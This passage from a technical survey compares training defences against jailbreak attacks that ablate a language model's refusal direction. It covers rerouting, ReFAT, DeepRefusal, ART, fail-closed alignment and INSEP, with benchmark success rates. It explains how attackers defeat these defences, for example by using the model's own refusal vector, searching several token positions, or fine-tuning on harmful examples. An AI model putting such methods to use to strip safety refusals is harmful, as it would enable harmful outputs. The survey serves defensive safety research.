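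If a harmful text originally gave the activation (3, 4) and now gives (4, 3), the cosine between the two is 24/25 = 0.96 and the loss is high. If it now gives (4, −3) instead, the cosine is 0. During training, the weight on the harmful texts falls and the weight on the ordinary ones rises.

Models that already refuse well rarely enter the harmful states, so training has nothing to redirect. Zou and colleagues addressed this by training on harmful answers without the requests that prompted them. For Llama 3 8B, they also added refusals to the ordinary texts so that the model would keep refusing normally. If an attack gets past the refusal, the model is meant to still refuse or produce incoherent text.

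In the paper's own tests, harmful compliance averaged over ten conditions fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B, with almost no loss in conversation scores. The success rate of one attack, which altered the refusal direction inside the model, fell from 91.2% to 8.7% on Llama 3 8B.

Later attacks got around the defence. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to an attack on the embeddings and reached a 100% success rate. Zou and colleagues had measured about 10% to 16%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also reached 100%, using prompts optimised against the defence by reinforcement learning.

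In the benchmark by Brugere and colleagues, the results vary greatly between models. The harm columns give the average over the five attacks.

| Model | Harm, undefended | Harm, rerouting | Coherence after rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.734 | 0.011 | 62.1% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.448 | 0.167 | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.600 | 0.151 | 90.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.311 | 0.212 | 99.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.465 | 0.462 | 99.5% |
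| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.504 | 0.517 | 99.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.283 | 0.291 | 100% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.642 | 0.656 | 99.8% |

Rerouting lowered harm a lot on the first three models, but it also made 9% to 38% of answers incoherent. It had almost no effect on the last four. The same settings were apparently too strong for some models and too weak for others. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025), which presents a related defence, also found more garbled text on Mistral than on its Llama 3 model, where only 3 of 320 harmful prompts led to garbled answers. The paper suggests that a model with weaker safety training needs a larger change to its activations, and that attacks on a model's internals push those activations even further.

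On Qwen 2.5 7B, tuning raised the composite from 0.459 to 0.763 with the best of 100 combinations of settings. Harm fell to between 0.011 and 0.031 under four of the attacks, including the automated search, but stayed at 0.824 under simple ablation. To save computation, Brugere and colleagues had chosen the settings using only the results under the affine variant and the supplied opening, so the selection did not penalise weakness to simple ablation. The automated search looks for versions of ablation that remove refusals, which need not be the ones that produce harmful answers. It can therefore do worse than simple ablation, even though it has many versions to choose from.

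### Default settings and missing attacks

INSEP had the highest average composite, 0.799, followed by representation rerouting at 0.563, ART at 0.556 and latent training at 0.517. The undefended models averaged 0.469. The comparison favours INSEP because Brugere and colleagues designed it and chose its training data partly by how well it did under their own attacks on Llama 3.2 1B. The attackers' example prompts also come largely from the same collections as that training data. On Llama 3.2 1B, however, simple ablation was no more effective against INSEP when the ablated direction came from an unrelated collection.

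The choice of settings, unlike these advantages, affects the comparison between latent training and no defence. Brugere and colleagues used the default settings for latent training on every model, and left it out of their search for better settings because of training problems. The defaults perturb the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, which suits the 32-layer Llama 3 8B on which Sheshadri and colleagues had tested the method. Llama 3.2 1B has only 16 layers, and the published settings list no alternative for it. This may have contributed to the model refusing everything after latent training, although OLMo 2 1B, which also has 16 layers, refused only 12% of harmless test prompts after the same training.

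The collapse was also easy to undo. In a side experiment, Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned the defended versions of Llama 3.2 1B on harmful examples for 100 steps. The latent-trained model, which had scored almost zero under all five attacks, reached 0.790, the highest score. The undefended model scored 0.727 and the model with the best defence scored 0.705, so none of the seven defences gave much protection against retraining.

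Better attacks on the activations would probably raise many of the scores. The benchmark does not include an attacker who optimises a direction on the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did on undefended ones. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes adaptive attacks on a newer defence, which plants a decoy signal for the attacker to remove instead of the refusal vector. Once the attackers adapted their estimate to the decoy, their success rate recovered to 0.65.

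On Llama 3.2 1B, attacks scored much higher when they could choose among a few more token positions. The main benchmark takes activations from the last token of the prompt. When Brugere and colleagues let three of the attacks choose among the last five tokens, the highest harm score was 0.776 against representation rerouting and 0.538 against ART, compared with at most 0.286 and 0.070 for any attack in the main benchmark. The highest score against INSEP rose from 0.146 to 0.328, then fell to 0.133 when INSEP's training covered all five positions. The test did not include latent training, so the results for that defence on the other models still rest on attacks that use a single token.

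## Training refusal to survive the removal of a direction

Latent training perturbs activations in whatever way raises the loss, and its objective does not single out the refusal vector. A developer who expects ablation can remove the refusal vector during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. This training can make refusal more robust, but it can also move refusal to a direction that the training does not remove, where an attacker can look for it again.

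### Ablation during training

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, proposed ReFAT as a less compute-intensive substitute for training against text attacks. They took prompts that had bypassed refusal in three models and measured how each attack had shifted the activations. For all four kinds of text attack they tried, the average shift pointed largely against the refusal vector. When they reset the component along that vector to its average on plain harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working. They concluded that ablating the refusal vector imitates the text attacks' effect on a model without requiring a search for prompts.

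They also claim that ablation comes close to the worst possible perturbation of the activations, but their evidence is weaker. They compared refusal vectors with 99 random vectors of the same length, and the refusal vectors from the last few layers ranked near the top. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any direction the model uses, so beating 99 of them is not hard. A perturbation found by gradient search would have been a better comparison.

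For a harmful request x with refusal y, ReFAT minimises

−q · E[log p(y | x, ablated)] − (1 − q) · E[log p(y | x)] − E[log p(answer | ordinary request)].

The parameter q sets how often training ablates the refusal vector on harmful requests. Ordinary requests always go through the unaltered model. Because training changes the activations, Yu and colleagues recompute the vector for every layer every four steps, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Training this way takes an average of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per step. Embedding and latent adversarial training need 11 of each, and R2D2 needs 2,566 forward passes and six backward passes.

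The table shows how often attacks succeeded in their tests, averaged over three automated graders. The ablation attack is the affine variant.

| Training | Llama 3 8B: ablation | Llama 3 8B: optimised string | Llama 3 8B: rewritten prompts | Mistral 7B: ablation | Gemma 7B: ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 85.6% | 92.8% |
| Refusal training, no adversary | 50.8% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 70.0% | 44.2% |
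| R2D2 | 43.9% | 22.5% | 19.4% | 44.6% | – |
| Embedding training | 36.5% | 11.8% | 16.1% | 67.2% | 64.4% |
| Latent training | 45.0% | 9.1% | 20.7% | – | – |
| ReFAT | 10.4% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 21.1% | 18.8% |

ReFAT defends much better than the other methods against ablation, which is nearly the same perturbation it trains on. Against optimised strings, embedding and latent training did slightly better than ReFAT on Llama 3. Neither of these two methods made a model more vulnerable to ablation than the undefended model. On Gemma, however, ablation succeeded more often after embedding training than after refusal training without an adversary.

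In these tests, ReFAT lowered Llama 3's general knowledge score only slightly, from 65.9% to 65.2%, and the model answered about as many harmless requests that look risky as before. The optimised strings that still worked often made the model switch to another language or to slang. Yu and colleagues suggest this happened because they computed the refusal vector from requests in ordinary English, and they recommend using more varied requests.

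Other groups have had trouble repeating the results. Brugere and colleagues wrote their own version, which had a lower composite score than no defence on five of their eight models. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, left ReFAT out of their comparison because it has no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its reported results. The method may depend on details missing from the published description, so the 10.4% is best read as one group's result with its own code.

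### A fixed direction or a fresh one

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepRefusal, which changes how training removes the direction. The method computes a single direction from the original model before training and keeps it fixed. Training removes this direction at randomly chosen layers and token positions, in the answer as well as the request. When layers and positions are each chosen with probability 0.5, a given layer loses the direction at a given token one time in four. The model therefore has to recover from many different partial failures. Xie and colleagues also added training examples in which an answer begins with harmful text and then turns into a refusal.

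They attacked each trained model with its own refusal vector and with the original model's, a comparison few other studies of defences have made. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Training | Llama 3 8B: borrowed vector | Llama 3 8B: own vector | Llama 2 7B: borrowed vector | Llama 2 7B: own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 92.5% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
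| Refusal training | 70.8% | 83.5% | 20.7% | 73.3% |
| Refusal training with harmful openings | 76.6% | 77.7% | 16.3% | 80.6% |
| Representation rerouting | 48.0% | 1.2% | 7.9% | 66.0% |
| Latent training | 87.5% | 91.0% | – | – |
| DeepRefusal | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 36.9% |

On Llama 3, DeepRefusal withstood both vectors. On Llama 2, it stopped the borrowed vector completely, but attacks using the model's own vector still succeeded 36.9% of the time. The model had learned to refuse without the old direction, but part of its refusal now depended on a new one that the attacker could compute.

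Refusal training without an adversary had a similar effect on Llama 2. It cut the borrowed vector's success rate from 90.4% to 20.7%, but the model's own vector still succeeded 73.3% of the time. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, the latent-trained Llama 2 also refused less under its own vector than under the released model's. Fine-tuning alone can evidently produce this pattern. It does not explain why the latent-trained model's vector also worked better on the other two models, and Xie and colleagues did not test a trained model's vector on other models.

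Representation rerouting shows the opposite pattern on Llama 3. The borrowed vector succeeded 48.0% of the time, and the model's own vector only 1.2%. An evaluator who tested only one kind of vector would badly misjudge at least one of these defences.

Latent training gave Llama 3 almost no protection against ablation in these tests. The own-vector attack succeeded 91.0% of the time on the latent-trained model and 92.5% on the undefended one. Yu and colleagues had measured 45.0% and 53.3%, respectively. The two groups used different versions of the attack and different graders, so their absolute figures are not comparable, but both found at most a modest benefit.

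Brugere and colleagues argue that training a model to survive the removal of one estimated direction makes its robustness depend on that estimate. An attacker can compute another direction using different prompts, a different layer or a different token. DeepRefusal's results on Llama 2 fit this objection well.

The results on Llama 3 fit it less well. Xie and colleagues attacked that model with directions found in three other ways, two of them optimisation methods by Wollschläger and colleagues and the third a linear classifier. These attacks succeeded on 47% to 91% of requests against the undefended model, but on at most 1.3% after DeepRefusal, which had trained the model against only one fixed direction.

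How often training removes the direction seems to matter a great deal. Xie and colleagues varied the probability of removal in separate runs on Llama 3.

| Probability | Borrowed vector succeeds | Own vector succeeds | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
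| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At 0.3, the model had learned to refuse without the old direction but was almost as vulnerable as before to attacks using a vector from its own internals. Heavier training at 0.5 nearly eliminated that weakness, though the model then refused more harmless requests. The same setting may have been too light for Llama 2.

One reply to the objection is to re-estimate the direction during training, as ReFAT does. In the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, the adversary looks for the worst perturbation of the current weights. A direction computed only once, before training, can become outdated as the model changes, so the model can satisfy the training objective by moving refusal to a different direction. Recomputing the direction prevents this because the adversary then targets refusal where it currently is.

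Recomputing the direction makes the adversary only partly adaptive, because it still computes the same kind of average from the same pool of prompts, while an attacker can use a different method or different prompts. The new estimates can also be poor. Xie and colleagues tried recomputing the direction during training and found it unstable. Often, adding the new direction no longer caused refusal or removing it no longer prevented refusal. The own-vector attack succeeded on 75.8% of requests after training with recomputed directions, compared with 0.2% after training with the fixed direction.

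That comparison is hard to reconcile with ReFAT's reported results, and another result gives reason for caution. When the attacker supplied the opening of the answer, the version with recomputed directions failed on 76.2% of requests, compared with 0.4% for DeepRefusal and 83.7% for the version without training on harmful openings. Recomputing a direction should not undo what a model has learned from those openings, so the version with recomputed directions may have gone wrong in some other way as well.

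ART, the method in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026), strengthens the adversary in another way. At each training step, it computes a direction at every layer, simulates ablation at each layer in turn and keeps the ablation that makes harmful answers most likely. It then updates the weights to make harmful answers less likely under that ablation. ReFAT and DeepRefusal reward refusal under ablation, whereas this part of ART's objective only penalises harmful answers. A separate term trains the unablated model to respond safely.

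ART cut the success rate of ablation by less than half. On harmful requests, the rate fell from 93% to 49% for Gemma 3 1B and from 99% to 65% for Llama 3.1 8B. These tests were strict, because the attacker tried ablation at many layers and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked. ART also made Gemma refuse 11% of ordinary harmless instructions, up from none.

ART did not protect Llama against fine-tuning on harmful examples. This attack succeeded 76.8% of the time with ART and 76.6% without it. Adding ART to an existing defence against fine-tuning reduced attack success to 43% under fine-tuning and 67% under ablation. Kuo and colleagues report that no defence they tested brought attack success down to the level of an unattacked model. They think robust safety will require removing harmful knowledge from the model, because training only refusal leaves that knowledge within an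 attacker's reach.

### Several directions, one round at a time

If a model responds to losing one refusal direction by building refusal on another, a developer can repeat the process deliberately, which is the idea behind fail-closed alignment. A safety system is fail-closed if it blocks access when part of it breaks, and fail-open if it lets everything through. Coalson and Hong argue that current language models are fail-open. These models may have several refusal directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, but removing one is often enough to make them comply.

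Each round of their method has three steps:

1. Search the current model for a direction that causes refusal when added and prevents it when removed. The search starts from a difference of means and improves it by optimisation.
2. Combine this direction with those from earlier rounds, and remove all of them from the activations at every layer and token position.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests while those directions are missing. On harmless requests, remove nothing and train the model to keep its predictions close to the original's.

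If r₁, …, r_k are the directions found so far, the second step replaces an activation h with

h′ = h − QQᵀh,

where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as r₁, …, r_k. With one direction, this is ordinary ablation.

Suppose the first two rounds found r₁ = (1, 0, 0) and r₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a harmful request produces the activation (5, 0, 2). Removing only r₂ subtracts 3r₂ and leaves (3.2, −2.4, 2). The model could still refuse using the 3.2 along r₁, so training would not force it to learn another way to refuse. Removing both directions leaves (0, 0, 2), so the model has to base its refusal on the third coordinate.

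Coalson and Hong ran ten rounds on each of five models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters and kept the checkpoint that did best on 50 held-out harmful prompts. In their main tests, six kinds of text attack succeeded against the fail-closed models 1.6% of the time, averaged over models and attacks, compared with 2.1% after latent training, 3.3% after DeepRefusal, 4.5% after embedding training and 11.1% after refusal training with harmful openings. The difference from latent training was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). Fail-closed models had a clearer advantage in ordinary use, answering 88.5% of harmless requests, compared with 77.6% for latent-trained models.

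The average obscures one weak result for the fail-closed model. On Gemma 2 9B, one of the six attacks succeeded against it on 21.5% of requests, but never against the latent-trained model or the one trained with DeepRefusal.

Most of the training rounds helped. On Gemma 2 2B, the average success rate of the four strongest attacks fell from 54.8% before training to 1.2% after seven rounds. The model's general ability and its answers to harmless requests changed little. Later rounds brought no clear further gain.

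Coalson and Hong tested whether removing all earlier directions matters by training variants that removed only the latest one. On Gemma 2 2B, text attacks succeeded five times as often against the variant. They then removed the ten directions found during training, one after another, from versions of Llama 3 8B trained each way. With all ten gone, the model trained with all earlier directions removed complied with 1% of harmful requests, while the variant complied with 97%.

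When Coalson and Hong added the variant's ten directions one at a time on harmless requests, five of them reduced the share the model answered to below 80%. The full method also produced five such directions, but more of its five had a very strong effect. So a model can have several directions that each cause refusal and still stop refusing when an attacker removes them together.

The gap between 97% and 1% somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two versions, because the full method trained the model to refuse with exactly those ten directions removed, while the variant was trained with at most one removed at a time. Searching the finished model for new directions would be a harder test. The results on text attacks are better evidence for the full method, because these attacks succeeded less often against it and neither version was trained against them.

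It is also unclear what the model uses to refuse once all ten directions are removed. The first five were clearly more active on harmful requests than harmless ones. Each text attack weakened these five unevenly, by 10% to 58%, so some refusal signal always remained. The other five were hardly active at all. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have built refusal in a nonlinear way that a search for directions doesn't detect. The results therefore support redundancy across about five directions, plus a mechanism that nobody has identified.

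Coalson and Hong normally trained the model on refusals and answers it had written itself. Using texts from other sources made text attacks succeed almost twice as often on Gemma 2 2B, and the model answered fewer harmless requests.

### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

The methods described so far leave a direction that an attacker can find, but try to keep the model refusing after that direction is removed. INSEP, which Brugere and colleagues tested in their own benchmark, instead tries to weaken the difference that the attacker uses to compute the direction.

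Let p be the component of an activation along the difference of means. INSEP measures how well p separates the two kinds of request at each layer with the ratio

d = (mean of p on harmful requests − mean of p on harmless requests)² / (variance on harmful + variance on harmless).

Suppose two harmful requests have components of 4 and 6, and two harmless ones have components of 1 and 3. The means are 5 and 2 and both variances are 1, so d = (5 − 2)²/(1 + 1) = 4.5. If training changes the harmful components to 2 and 4 and the harmless ones to 1.5 and 3.5, the means become 3 and 2.5, d falls to 0.5²/2 = 0.125, and the two groups mostly overlap. The model cannot lower d by shrinking all its activations, because dividing every component by ten divides both the squared difference and the variances by 100.

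INSEP recomputes the direction for every batch of prompts and concentrates on the layers with the highest ratios. It also has an adversary, which selects data instead of perturbing activations. The adversary picks the harmful and harmless prompts in each batch that are easiest to tell apart, and training then makes their representations more similar. This addresses part of the objection about a single estimate, because the prompts and the direction keep changing.

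A model could reach d = 0 by losing all ability to recognise harmful requests, which would also end its refusals. Brugere and colleagues therefore add three terms to the loss:

λ_d · d/d₀ + λ_r · R + λ_c · C + λ_p · P.

The first term is d divided by its value before training, d₀, so it starts at 1. R is low when the model is likely to repeat the original model's refusals of harmful requests, and C is low when it is likely to repeat the original's answers to harmless ones. Both leave out cases that the original model got wrong. P is low when the model still refuses after an opening that sounds compliant. The λ's set the weight of each term.

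A model can meet both aims at once because it can tell two groups apart even when their means are the same. Suppose harmful requests give the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless ones give (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have the mean (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and gives no direction to remove. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every harmful request and −1 for every harmless one, and a network with nonlinear steps can compute that product. It is unknown whether INSEP-trained models do anything similar, but they kept refusing under most of the ablation attacks in the benchmark, so they must rely on something that remains after the estimated direction is removed.

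Attackers could still succeed by using more than a difference of means. INSEP reduces the separation along one direction at a time, while a model may refuse through several. Brugere and colleagues think their method could reduce it along several directions jointly, but they have not tested this. They know of no attack that edits a model's weights using a nonlinear estimate of refusal, and they expect one to appear. *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2026) shows that ablation is the weakest change that moves an activation to the boundary of a linear classifier for refusal, so even a model that fully resists ablation may fail under a stronger change.
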